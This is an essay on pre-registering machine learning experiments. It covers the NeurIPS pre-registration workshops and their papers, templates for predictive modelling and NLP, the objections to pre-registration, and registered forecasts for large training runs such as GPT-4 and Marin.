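Bertinetto, Henriques and Albanie then moved the workshop to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and ran it online with Michela Paganini and Gül Varol on 11 December 2020. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) called this a full pilot study. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they had to assess the experimental design and the case for the idea. Authors could support that case only with theory or earlier published evidence.

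The third workshop took place at NeurIPS on 13 December 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues wrote in *The pre-registration workshop* that it followed a number of requests to repeat the event. Alex Hernández-García and Hazel Doughty joined the organisers that year. There appears to have been no fourth workshop.

In the first stage of the 2021 process, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, excluding references, with an experimental protocol and no experimental results. Reviewers had about a week to read the proposals in September, authors replied in early October, and the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October. Authors with accepted proposals presented them at the workshop and had until early May 2022 to submit a full paper for the second stage. The organisers recommended adding no more than four pages for the experiments.

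In the second stage, reviewers checked whether the authors had made a good-faith attempt to complete their proposed experiments. This is looser than the usual standard for a registered report. At least one team passed after running half of its experiments and explaining why it hadn't run the rest.

### How many plans became papers

*Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), a page in the Computer Vision Foundation's open archive, lists five papers from the first workshop. *Journals starting with prer*, part of VisionBib's bibliography of the field, lists the same five and two more, one on compressing GIF images and one on visual commonsense reasoning.

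The second workshop produced by far the most papers. Its volume in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, was published in July 2021 and contains 23 full papers. One of the workshop's eight contributed talks, on antagonistic agents in Markov games, has no full paper in the volume, so the organisers must have accepted at least 24 proposals.

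The organisers accepted ten proposals in 2021, but only three appear to have become full papers. *Elevating Perceptual Sample Quality in PCs through Differentiable Sampling* (Lang, Mundt and colleagues, 2022) is about the quality of images from probabilistic circuits, a type of generative model. *On Challenges in Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Narayanan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) examines how a model can learn from unlabelled data and still work on data from a new source. *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022) sets out to compare control algorithms in an environment that keeps changing while the algorithm computes its next action. Its abstract gives two goals, to measure performance while accounting for the computation required and to identify the main difficulties, but no hypothesis that the results could contradict.

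The other seven proposals covered subjects such as video compression, data augmentation and ways to test explanations of a model's decisions. Their authors may have found nothing, run out of time or published elsewhere, which they were free to do because the proposals did not count as formal publications. Because the workshop left a public list of accepted plans, readers can still try to trace the seven by looking for later papers or writing to the authors, as Franco and colleagues did for the TESS experiments.

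### Three plans and their results

Active learning reduces the amount of data that people have to label. A model trains on a small labelled set, called the initial pool, and then repeatedly selects more examples for people to label. Researchers normally choose the initial pool at random. In *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020) predicted that a more carefully chosen pool would give lower error, and that the advantage would shrink as the labelled set grew. They planned to test this on four image datasets, with ten methods for selecting later examples and five repeats of each experiment.

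Most of the carefully chosen pools did no better than random ones. The exception was a pool of images that a small generative network, a variational autoencoder, had found hard to reconstruct. Models that started with this pool did much worse at first, by about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They later overtook the others on that dataset in six of seven configurations. On the other three datasets, models ended up with similar accuracy whichever pool they started with.

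Chandra and colleagues had committed to four datasets and several kinds of pool, and they concluded that the results were inconclusive. In an ordinary paper, they could have presented the autoencoder as the proposed method and CIFAR-100 as the main test. They then looked for an explanation and found that four of the ten classes the autoencoder selected most often were also among the ten hardest for the final model. Two random sets of ten classes out of 100 would share one class on average, and four or more less than 1 percent of the time. But the team made this comparison only after noticing the odd result, and left the question to future work.

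The team also changed much of the plan and listed the changes. They repeated each experiment three times instead of five, tested seven of the ten selection methods, and dropped planned experiments that mixed hard and easy images. On one dataset they left out another method because a single run took over 100 hours on their graphics card. They also replaced three of the five planned ways of choosing the pool with two newer ones, to make the test stronger. If either replacement had succeeded, readers might have wondered whether the team switched after seeing poor results from the original techniques. Neither did, so the switch casts less doubt on the conclusion.

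Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, registered a sweep, though not over model size in the usual sense. They studied networks that control a simulated robot or car. The connections start at random and change while the network is in control, following learning rules found by evolutionary search. In earlier work, every connection had its own rule. An animal's genome is far too small to specify every connection in its brain, and Palm and his colleagues predicted that making connections share a limited number of rules would similarly help a network adapt to new conditions.

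For a network with N connections and M rules, they defined ρ = N/M and planned to test ρ at 1, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and N. The search had to learn which rule each connection should use, which took one parameter for every pairing of a connection with a rule:

N × M = N²/ρ

Halving ρ doubles the number of parameters, and the versions with ρ below 32 needed too much memory for the team to run. They tried ρ = 128 first, and it failed completely. The standard four-legged robot travelled an average distance of about zero, compared with 928 for a network with one rule per connection and 1,545 for an ordinary network with fixed weights. They then tested the other values only on the standard robot, not on the car. Excluding ρ = 1, which the baseline covered, the team ran six of the 12 planned combinations of ratio and task.

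Stopping was reasonable, because a network that hasn't learned a task can't show how well it adapts to a new version of it. But it also meant that the experiment never tested the hypothesis. Palm and colleagues said that their results did not support the hypothesis and blamed a difficult optimization problem. They pointed to parallel work that had reduced the number of rules by gradually merging similar ones and had improved adaptation. They also described several attempts to make their method work, under a heading that marked the analysis as post hoc. The best of these, a different optimizer, raised the distance to 555.

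The third plan concerned neural networks that predict how a mechanical structure will move. Such networks often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem known as domain shift. Martinez, Najera-Flores and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting Domain Shift in Trained Neural Networks*, proposed making 48 predictions for every time step, each with a different random part of the network switched off. If the predictions disagreed too much, the method would treat this as a sign of domain shift and correct the main prediction, either replacing it with the average or moving it in the direction of their skew.

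The team had set the threshold for a correction at a standard deviation of 10 percent of the predicted value. Several predictions exceeded this even under the training conditions, where nothing had shifted. The researchers reported results for both the registered threshold and a second one, based on the highest uncertainty seen under the training conditions. This is a good way to handle a mistake in a plan, because readers can see both sets of results. The method as proposed did not significantly improve the predictions.

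Martinez and colleagues also changed how they tested the networks. They had planned to train them on a simplified simulation of a jointed structure and then test them on measurements from the real one, whose physics the simulation could not fully capture. The measurements turned out to be insufficient, so the researchers tested the networks on the same simulation with its stiffness changed. They disclosed the substitution, but the study no longer tested whether the method could make up for physics missing from a simulation.

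### A registered sweep over network width

One of the 2020 papers, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2020), registered a sweep over network size and a prediction about the direction of the trend. The researchers built a simple model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. They asked whether three of its features would protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. One feature was width, since the cerebellum has a single, very wide layer of neurons where artificial networks tend to have many narrower ones.

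The researchers planned to vary the width from 1,000 to 50,000 neurons, with two seeds, and expected robustness to rise with width. They later extended the range to 200,000. At that width the model has about 159 million connections, but training adjusts only two million of them. The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits that the plain version of the model classified correctly under attack. The simpler attack changes the image in one step, and the stronger one refines the change over 40 steps.

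| Neurons | One step, small change | One step, large change | 40 steps, small change | 40 steps, large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 37.5 | 20.1 | 15.7 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 38.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 43.9 | 22.1 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| 200,000 | 45.2 | 22.9 | 15.3 | 0.6 |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy more than doubles as the network gets wider. Under the 40-step attack with a small change, it rises until the width reaches 10,000 neurons, then falls slightly. With a large change, it falls from 1.3 to 0.6 percent, although all the scores are close to zero. An author could therefore have reported that robustness grows with width, levels off or declines. The registered plan listed all four measures but did not say which would decide the question. Liu and colleagues reported every measure and described the overall improvement as subtle.

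They disclosed that they had extended the range. The extension made little difference, since no score in the table changes by more than 1.3 points between 50,000 and 200,000 neurons. If the trend had reversed beyond 50,000, readers could still have checked the result for the registered range.

Their other two changes, sparse connections and a gradual weakening of connections (modelled by subtracting a running average), are harder to assess. The full model, which combined both with a wide layer, scored 55.8 percent under the 40-step attack with a small change, compared with 14.8 for a basic version and 48.2 for a conventional deep network. The paper nevertheless reports no significant improvement in robustness, partly because the full model scored only 4.9 percent when the change was large.

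A gain like this can be an illusion. These attacks use the slope of the model's error to find a damaging change, and they can fail when the slope is uninformative, even if the model is easy to fool. The plan included checks for this problem, known as gradient masking. Liu and his colleagues skipped them, saying they had found no considerable improvement, so nobody knows whether the rise from 14.8 to 55.8 was real.

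They also raised the batch size, the number of images processed together, from the registered 10 to 50 to save time. When they tried a batch size of one, the full model's score rose to 95.2 percent. They put this result in an appendix because it was outside the protocol, and suspected that they had not tuned the attack properly for the new batch size. That was cautious, but the score seems to depend heavily on batch size, and they did not report it for the registered size of 10.

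Their list of modifications omits one difference. The plan set the step size of the 40-step attack at 0.01, but the appendix to the finished paper lists 0.1, as large as the entire change allowed in the easier test. One of the figures may be a misprint, and the researchers had said they would tune the attack. Still, they wrote that they had made no other changes, and readers can notice this one only by comparing two tables.

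The workshops barely tested registered reports on scaling claims. Of the 23 abstracts from 2020, only the cerebellum study's mentions varying network width or parameter count. Another paper found that adding some free parameters to a model of three-dimensional shapes had more effect when the model's internal code was small, but this was a detail in a study of something else. Among the 2019 papers, the closest in subject is by Emir Konuk and Kevin Smith, on the relation between network architecture and complexity. Liu and colleagues predicted only the direction of a trend. They did not fit a curve to small networks and register a forecast for a larger one, the kind of claim that developers of large models rely on.

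The papers suggest what would go wrong in a larger registered sweep. Chandra and colleagues cut repeats because of limited time and computing power, Palm and colleagues lost the settings with the most parameters because they ran out of memory, and Liu and colleagues changed the batch size for speed. When a team runs short of compute, it usually drops the runs that need the most. In a sweep over model size, those are the runs with the largest models, which matter most to a claim about scale. A plan could allow for this by stating in advance which sizes the team will drop first and what it will still be able to conclude without them.

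### Positive results compared with psychology

The organisers wanted negative results to be published, and they were. The opening talk in 2021 summarised positive and negative results from earlier years, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), but the written programme gives no figures. In a rough count of the abstracts in the 2020 volume, seven report that the idea worked or showed promise, six report a failure or an inconclusive result, two are mixed, and eight give no clear outcome. Several of those eight still read like proposals.

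Of the 15 papers with clear results, seven (47 percent) were positive. Depending on how the eight unclear papers turned out, the share of positive results among all 23 could be from 30 to 65 percent. The workshop's rate does not measure the same thing as the rates in the psychology comparison that Wiseman and Watt cite, though it is close to the 44 percent found there for pre-registered work (against 96 percent for other papers). The psychology figures measure support for stated hypotheses, while only ten of the 23 workshop abstracts mention a hypothesis. Many of the others propose a method and report how well it performed. There is also no matched group of ordinary machine learning papers to compare with the workshop papers.

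Even a matched group would not show how much of the difference came from the format, because authors chose whether to submit to the workshop. A team that expects to beat the best existing score has good reason to wait for the result and submit to the more prestigious main conference, while a less confident team has more to gain from a workshop that will publish the paper either way. The workshop's proposals may therefore have been less likely to succeed from the start, which would have lowered its rate of positive results even if its rules had no effect on how authors ran or reported their experiments. The psychology comparison has the same problem, since psychologists also choose which studies to submit as registered reports.

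Selection could also work in the other direction. Reviewers who see no results have to choose proposals that seem likely to be informative, and some may favour ideas with strong support from earlier work, which are more likely to succeed. If researchers abandoned the seven unfinished proposals from 2021 because their experiments failed, the published papers from that year give too favourable a picture, even though reviewers were willing to accept negative results.

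The individual papers are better evidence than the overall rate. Proceedings of Machine Learning Research published a study in which a mixture of quantum and classical computing failed to learn two Atari games, and another in which a video generator kept producing the same output. Papers like these would have struggled to get into a conference that judges methods by their scores. But the old incentives remained. One of the successful papers reports a new state-of-the-art score for video generation, the kind of claim the organisers had hoped to make less important.

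### Registered reports in software engineering

Software engineering researchers tried the format in the same period. MSR (2020), the programme of the Mining Software Repositories conference, announced a pilot track for registered reports and cited the format's success in other disciplines. Authors could submit a plan with their hypotheses and expected outcome for feedback before collecting data. The accepted studies included one on whether explicit review strategies help programmers review code and one that would check a large number of bug fixes by hand.

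Checking bug fixes by hand takes so much work that few authors would do it before submitting a plan. In machine learning, a small experiment on a public dataset may take only a few hours, so reviewers can be less sure that the authors don't already know roughly how it will turn out. For example, Liu and colleagues mentioned in their plan that preliminary experiments had suggested one of the three features might improve robustness.

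## Templates for predictive modelling and the objections to them

Researchers who plan a study on a public dataset have often used the data before, so a useful template has to separate what they already know from what they have yet to find out. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a template for studies that predict an outcome from whatever information is available. Researchers fill in a short form in two stages and have a third party time-stamp it. Unlike the workshop format, this template doesn't require reviewers.

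Predictive studies already have one safeguard. Researchers fit several models to training data, compare them on validation data, and then score the best one once on unused test data. The safeguard fails if they see a disappointing test score and go back to improve the model. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and the test has 1,000 questions. The best score will be about two points too high by chance if the models' errors are independent. The excess will be somewhat smaller if they make similar mistakes.

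Holding back test data also doesn't constrain how researchers define the problem. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how often people share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts could be almost 100 percent accurate, while a model that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35 percent of the variation. Few posts get that many reposts. If one in a hundred did, a model that always answered "no" would be 99 percent accurate. A team that tried both versions could publish the first as a success and drop the second without misusing the test data.

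### The template field by field

Researchers complete phase A before they train anything. By then they may have checked single variables for missing values or odd ranges, but not how the variables relate to the outcome. They complete phase B after choosing a model but before opening the test data. The examples come from the template's illustration, which predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

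| Field | What the researcher records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Research question | The problem under study | Who will survive? |
| A.2 Dependent variable | The outcome and its measurement | Survived or died |
| A.3 Independent variables | The features used for prediction | All 11, narrowed by an automatic procedure |
| A.4 Training data | Where it comes from | Passenger records, part of them kept for validation |
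| A.5 Test data | New data or a split of the old | A random 20 percent |
| A.6 Transformations | Any filtering or recoding | Remove cases with missing values |
| A.7 Metrics | Measures of success, with thresholds | Precision among the 100 highest-ranked cases, or alternatives |
| A.8 Baselines | Methods for comparison | Logistic regression on the same features |
| A.9 Anything else | Other commitments | None |
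| B.1 Prediction method | The chosen type of model | Random forest |
| B.2 Training | Seeds, hyperparameters, compute budget | Seed 42, 100 trees, tenfold cross-validation |
| B.3 Test data access | Any earlier contact with the test data | None |
| B.4 Further analyses | Secondary or exploratory plans | Accuracy by gender and class |
| B.5 Changes | Departures from phase A | Dropped sex and age |

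Fields A.2, A.6 and A.7 address the repost problem by making a team choose between counting reposts and setting a threshold before it knows which version looks better. The example for A.7 is a poor model to copy because it joins several metrics with "or". It may only illustrate possible answers, but a researcher who registered it as written could still pick a metric after seeing the results. Field B.5 lets researchers change the plan after training, provided they list the changes before they know the test result.

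A study of model size would have to specify its sizes, checkpoints, seeds, tuning budgets and the functional form of its curve in phase A, which has no fields for them. Hofman and colleagues leave the type of model to phase B because a test score is valid whichever model the researchers choose, but they make an exception for studies whose question concerns a particular type, and every scaling claim falls under that exception. Once a team has trained six sizes and looked at their validation losses, it has seen the trend it means to report, so registering these choices in phase B would be too late.

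### Six students try it

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning use the template in separate 90-minute video sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers using a 2016 survey of American high school seniors. They could choose among 12 possible outcomes, such as agreement with "Life often seems meaningless", and 24 predictors, such as sleep and television. Beforehand they received a copy of the data with the values in each column shuffled, so they could study each variable but not the correlations between variables.

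The six students chose four different outcomes and six different types of model. Five of them predicted categories, and their accuracy on the test data ranged from 34 to 71 percent. These scores are a poor guide to who did best, because the student with 71 percent had merged five possible answers into two, which makes guessing easier, while the student with 34 percent had kept all five. The researchers had also left out the baselines field because they did not assume that the students knew earlier work on the problem, so there is no simple method to compare the scores with. Any of the six plans would have been a respectable registration, and each would have supported a different statement about how predictable teenage depression is.

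The template changed how some students worked. Several had to be reminded to commit to one approach, and the researchers think that without the template these students would probably have tried both categories and numerical scores and kept whichever did better in training. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Another had forgotten to specify how to average a metric across categories and used field B.5 to report the choice.

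The template did less to change what they thought they could do after a bad result. When asked how they would respond to a disappointing test score, three said they would keep to the plan or look for the cause without reporting a new score. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as shrinking the network or trying other combinations of features. Two of these three also believed they could keep updating the registration as they went. One of them had skipped validation and trained a network that scored about 91 percent on its training data and 34 percent on the test. The template did not prevent this overfitting, but testing once on unseen data revealed it.

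The study can't measure how much the template helps because it had six students from one department and no comparison group. The researchers were also present to explain the form and point out vague answers, which they could not do for most users. One of them, Jessica Hullman, notes in the blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that the problems appeared even with this help. She calls registration an honour system and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

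### Questions for language research

Two years earlier, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, had proposed forms for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. Their forms differ by type of paper:

- **Experiments:** the hypotheses and key assumptions, what varies and what the authors measure, software, hardware, parameter settings, the dataset and its split, and the metric, including which implementation of it.
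- **Reproductions:** what would count as success or failure, the margin of error, and how much time the authors will spend.
- **Error analyses:** which errors the authors expect, how they will sample outputs, and how many people will judge them.
- **New datasets and surveys:** the purpose and sampling strategy of a dataset, or the search terms and inclusion rules of a survey.

The experiment form also covers how familiar researchers are with an existing dataset and how far it shaped their hypotheses. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish three things called data: the training and test sets, the model's outputs, and human judgments of those outputs. They argue that registration can still be worthwhile when the training and test sets already exist, as long as the outputs and judgments do not.

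The reproduction form is particularly well suited to re-tests of training techniques. If one paper reports that an optimizer is 1.4 times as fast as AdamW and another team measures 1.1, readers can argue about whether the second result confirms the first. A margin of error fixed in advance would settle the question. The experiment form handles problems of scale less well. It has a question about parameter settings, but none about whether the baseline will get as much tuning as the new method or which model sizes the researchers will include.

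A more recent template, from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), comes closer to addressing selective scale reporting, though it is meant for behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Researchers using it list exact model versions. If they plan to test whether a finding holds across models, they also name every model beforehand and report the result for each. The same rule applied to model sizes would prevent a team from testing six sizes and reporting only the four that form a neat trend.

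### When most work is exploratory

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents many of the objections as a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who supports registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart first objects that many projects start from curiosity about how a model behaves. A 2019 study of a multilingual model found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures, and the researchers could hardly have listed in advance every pattern that turned out to matter. If registration became a mark of quality, supervisors might steer students away from such work.

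Zeny replies that exploratory studies would not have to register, but this works only if authors admit which studies are exploratory. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory but follow the form of confirmatory research. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, make a similar argument about statistics, based partly on a survey of 115 biostatistics articles. They place studies on a continuum, with the first evaluation of a new method by its inventors near the exploratory end and a test of a precise claim about an existing method, such as that it is a certain number of times faster than another, near the confirmatory end.

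By this standard, a sweep that ends in very large models is usually a good candidate for registration. Few teams pay for such runs without first forming an expectation from smaller ones, and writing it down takes little effort. Unexpected results at the largest size would still be worth reporting as exploratory. Socart mentions a 2020 study by Zhao and Bethard in which fine-tuning changed a model's attention to suit its task, but only in smaller models. That result is interesting whether or not anyone predicted it, and a registered follow-up with more model sizes could test whether size explains the difference.

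### Plans written after pilot runs

Socart imagines Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with head injuries. He has two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. After looking at the soldiers, he registers only the second. He has presented an observation as a prediction and left out the failed hypothesis.

Few language papers collect data, so Zeny's suggestion to register before data collection rarely applies to them. Vaccaro's template instead has authors disclose their pilot work: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Most papers don't disclose this. Authors who use the template could still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement that colleagues might later contradict or logs might disprove.

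Pilot work leaves a lot of room for selective reporting. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. The tests covered 2,430 combinations of nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers, and the results ran from reverse anchoring to effects well above the usual human range. An author could have chosen three models from different families, reported that all three showed anchoring, and presented this as a robustness check.

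The economist John Horton and his colleagues have argued that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because they make it easier to search for a result. Expensive runs need it somewhat less, since no team can quietly train a 70-billion-parameter model ten times and keep the best run. But once the runs exist, trying another metric, checkpoint or window of sizes takes little extra work, and the small models at the bottom of a sweep are cheap to repeat. High costs also offer hardly any protection when a study evaluates models that others have already trained. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem by tying the plan to a model not yet released.

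### Safe ideas and publication bias

Registration might make publication bias worse. Socart argues that if reviewers accept studies based on their plans but still hope for positive results, authors will propose small improvements that are almost certain to work. A public prediction may also make authors more attached to their idea and more inclined to read the results in its favour. Zeny answers that reviewers who haven't seen the results cannot mark a study down for negative ones. This answer applies only to registered reports, not to ordinary registrations.

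Søgaard and colleagues offer thought experiments but no data on this point. The psychology comparisons described earlier found that pre-registered studies reported positive results no more often than other studies, which is some evidence against the fear that registration makes authors defend their predictions harder. The comparisons don't show whether authors who pre-registered chose safer questions.

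Socart also thinks negative results are scarce because they take much more work to establish than positive ones. How much more depends on how broadly authors word the hypothesis, as with the re-tests of training techniques. For example, one well-run comparison can contradict the claim "This technique cuts the compute needed by at least 10 percent at seven billion parameters, with these settings."

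Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, objects that a null result is only an absence of evidence, so publishing more null results does not balance the positive ones. This is right for a small, noisy experiment, but if repeated runs narrow the possible saving to between minus 2 and plus 3 percent, a developer has learned that the technique isn't worth adopting at that size.

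The objection that pre-registration favours safe ideas is stronger for expensive runs. A failed prediction about a large model is embarrassing as well as costly, and a company can avoid the embarrassment by registering only predictions it is sure of. But large budgets already discourage risky ideas, so registration may add little further caution.

### Whether open code and data are enough

Rubin mainly argues that readers don't need to know what researchers originally planned. A registered plan lets readers compare the final analysis with the intended one, which he calls historical transparency. He prefers contemporary transparency, meaning public data and code, a clear rationale for the analysis, and checks of whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses.

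Rubin's example is a study that tests whether jelly beans of 20 colours cause acne and finds a link only for green ones, with a p-value of 0.023. If the claim is that jelly beans of some colour are linked to acne, the corrected threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the result is not significant. Anyone who opens the public data will see all 20 colours. An author could delete the other 19, but that would be fraud, and a fraudulent author could also write a "plan" after seeing the results. If the claim is only about green jelly beans, Rubin thinks the other tests don't matter. This last step is doubtful, because an author who writes about green because its p-value was the lowest will probably report too large an effect, just as the best of 20 useless training techniques will look better than it is.

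Rubin also sees no harm in finding a hypothesis in the earlier literature after seeing the results, because the new data played no part in creating that hypothesis. He expects readers to recognise weak or contrived explanations. This argument relies heavily on theory, and van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that large parts of language research have little of it. Earlier papers have proposed reasons for scores to rise, fall, jump or recover as models grow, so an author can cite a respectable explanation for almost any curve.

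Vaccaro replies that shared code lets others repeat the analysis the authors kept but doesn't show the versions they discarded. It also leaves the search for alternatives to reviewers with little time and readers who must pay for their own experiments.

For a sweep, the answer depends on what the team releases. If it publishes every run, with checkpoints and scores, readers can try every window and metric themselves, and Rubin is largely right about choices made after training. But Li and colleagues found in their survey that most teams release much less. Readers also can't tell from a public archive whether a team left out a failed run, which many researchers would regard as tidying up rather than fraud, and few readers could afford to train the missing model. Rubin accepts that registration may be useful where openness is lacking, as it often is with large training runs.

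Søgaard and colleagues reach a similar position by asking how much harm a false result does. They would require registration only where mistakes could do serious harm, as in legal or medical applications, because other researchers can usually repeat a language experiment quickly and correct it. They recognise that pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of text, is an exception, and suggest perhaps requiring registration for very large runs. They would also add questions about computing resources to van Miltenburg's experiment form, since early feedback is most valuable when a mistake would waste a lot of compute.

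### Scooped plans

A public plan gives competitors an idea before the researchers who proposed it have any results. Socart also warns that, because registering an idea takes less work than testing it, a researcher could claim a topic, discourage others from pursuing it, and never finish. But if others may use the plan freely, the laboratory with the most computers could finish first.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that registrations can stay private. The Open Science Framework allows an embargo of up to four years, and AsPredicted, a similar service, lets authors keep a plan private indefinitely. The time stamp still proves who had the idea first. But a plan that stays private forever does nothing to reveal studies that go unpublished (the file drawer problem), so an embargo with an end date is the better compromise.

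Scooping is a more serious objection for commercial developers than for most academics. Small laboratories are unlikely to copy an expensive sweep, but rival companies could, and a detailed plan might reveal the size of an unreleased model or the make-up of its training data. An embargo on the plan until the model's release would address much of this objection.

### Plans that go out of date

A plan can also become obsolete while researchers are carrying it out. A provider may withdraw a model or change it without changing its name, and a better baseline may appear. Registration can slow a project further. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI conferences and journals to require registration, which none did when they wrote. They also cite a survey in which researchers associated it with more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. Van Miltenburg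 and colleagues say that in their experience registration adds little work, because authors have to describe their methods eventually.

Writing a plan takes a few days, which is little compared with the months spent preparing and training large models. A team that trains its own models also keeps the weights, so no provider can change them partway through the study. The greater risk is that something goes wrong in a run the team can't afford to repeat. Vaccaro's template allows for this with decision rules written in advance, such as giving the model more context if its accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 percent. For a sweep, the team could commit to restarting once from the last good checkpoint with half the learning rate if training becomes unstable at the largest size, and to reporting that size as failed if the restart doesn't work.

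## Registered forecasts of large training runs

Developers almost always forecast the final loss of a very large run before starting it, and recording that forecast with a date takes little extra work. OpenAI did this privately for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Marin, an open laboratory, has since done it publicly.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described forecasts of two quantities. The first was GPT-4's final loss. Researchers trained smaller models with the same method, none of them using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

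L(C) = a·C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss floor. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. On the published chart, GPT-4 falls almost exactly on the curve.

The second quantity was GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's tests. OpenAI used the formula

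−(average of log pass rate) = α/C^k

with α and k as constants to fit. Taking logarithms gives hard problems more weight. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, its ordinary average is 50 percent, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of only 30 percent. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the formula breaks down on any problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the other 149 into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts internally before training ended. The smaller models behind these forecasts used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

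The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, which has about 25 problems, or 15 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one, but it gave no figures. OpenAI sorted the problems by the results of smaller models, so GPT-4's own results could not influence the groups, but they could have influenced which group OpenAI chose to plot. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize on which earlier models had got worse with size but GPT-4 did well.

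Outsiders could verify very little of this. They had no dated copy of either forecast, no results from the smaller runs beyond the dots on a chart, and no access to the code used for testing. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and the chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders also could not tell whether OpenAI had registered other forecasts that failed.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the measured pretraining losses of its models, including GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the release, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that the series may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Outsiders can use the series to follow progress from model to model, but to check a forecast they would also need the dated forecast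 and the runs it was based on.

### Marin's public record

David Hall and Percy Liang created Marin at Stanford University in 2024. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring frontier AI to academic researchers. Marin's contributors declare an experiment by opening an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, where each issue is a numbered public thread with dated entries. They describe what they want to find out, link the code and live charts of the run, and later add their conclusion. The charts come from Weights & Biases, which logs a run's loss as it trains. The issue and the charts stay online even if the experiment fails.

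Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a page in the project's documentation, pairs issues with their charts and one-line conclusions. One early entry concerns z-loss, a small penalty that keeps a model's raw output scores from growing too large. The team concluded that it seemed harmless and adopted it, an unremarkable result that many laboratories would not have written up. Larry Dial, who led the design of Marin's largest model, later gave a much stronger reason to keep the penalty. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), he reports that without it, loss blew up in models trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount.

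The record also includes expensive mistakes. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team guessed the hyperparameters for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model and launched on whatever chips were available. The loss began to spike, and the team had to change the model's architecture during the run. According to Marin's retrospective on the model, the team also changed the batch size twice because its hardware changed. The run ended with a cooldown, a stage in which developers lower the learning rate and switch to better data. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the first cooldown revealed contamination from a mathematics dataset and a sudden shift in the loss. The team traced the shift to the way it shuffled the data, fixed both problems and ran the cooldown again.

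A complete record of a training run lets readers follow the team's decisions, but without a registered plan they have no earlier forecast to compare with the result. For example, Marin's retrospective on its earlier eight-billion-parameter model states that the training phases "were not planned in advance" and that the team reacted to changing deadlines and newly available data.

GitHub issues are also a weaker registry than the Open Science Framework, which freezes a plan once researchers submit it. Authors can edit their issues, although GitHub normally keeps a history of the edits. Marin's issues are also hard to review because there are so many. By October 2026 their numbering, which also covers proposed code changes, had passed 10,000. Open Athena offers a search tool for asking questions about this material. Anyone estimating Marin's failure rate from the issues would first have to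 decide which ones count as experiments.

### Delphi's forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model

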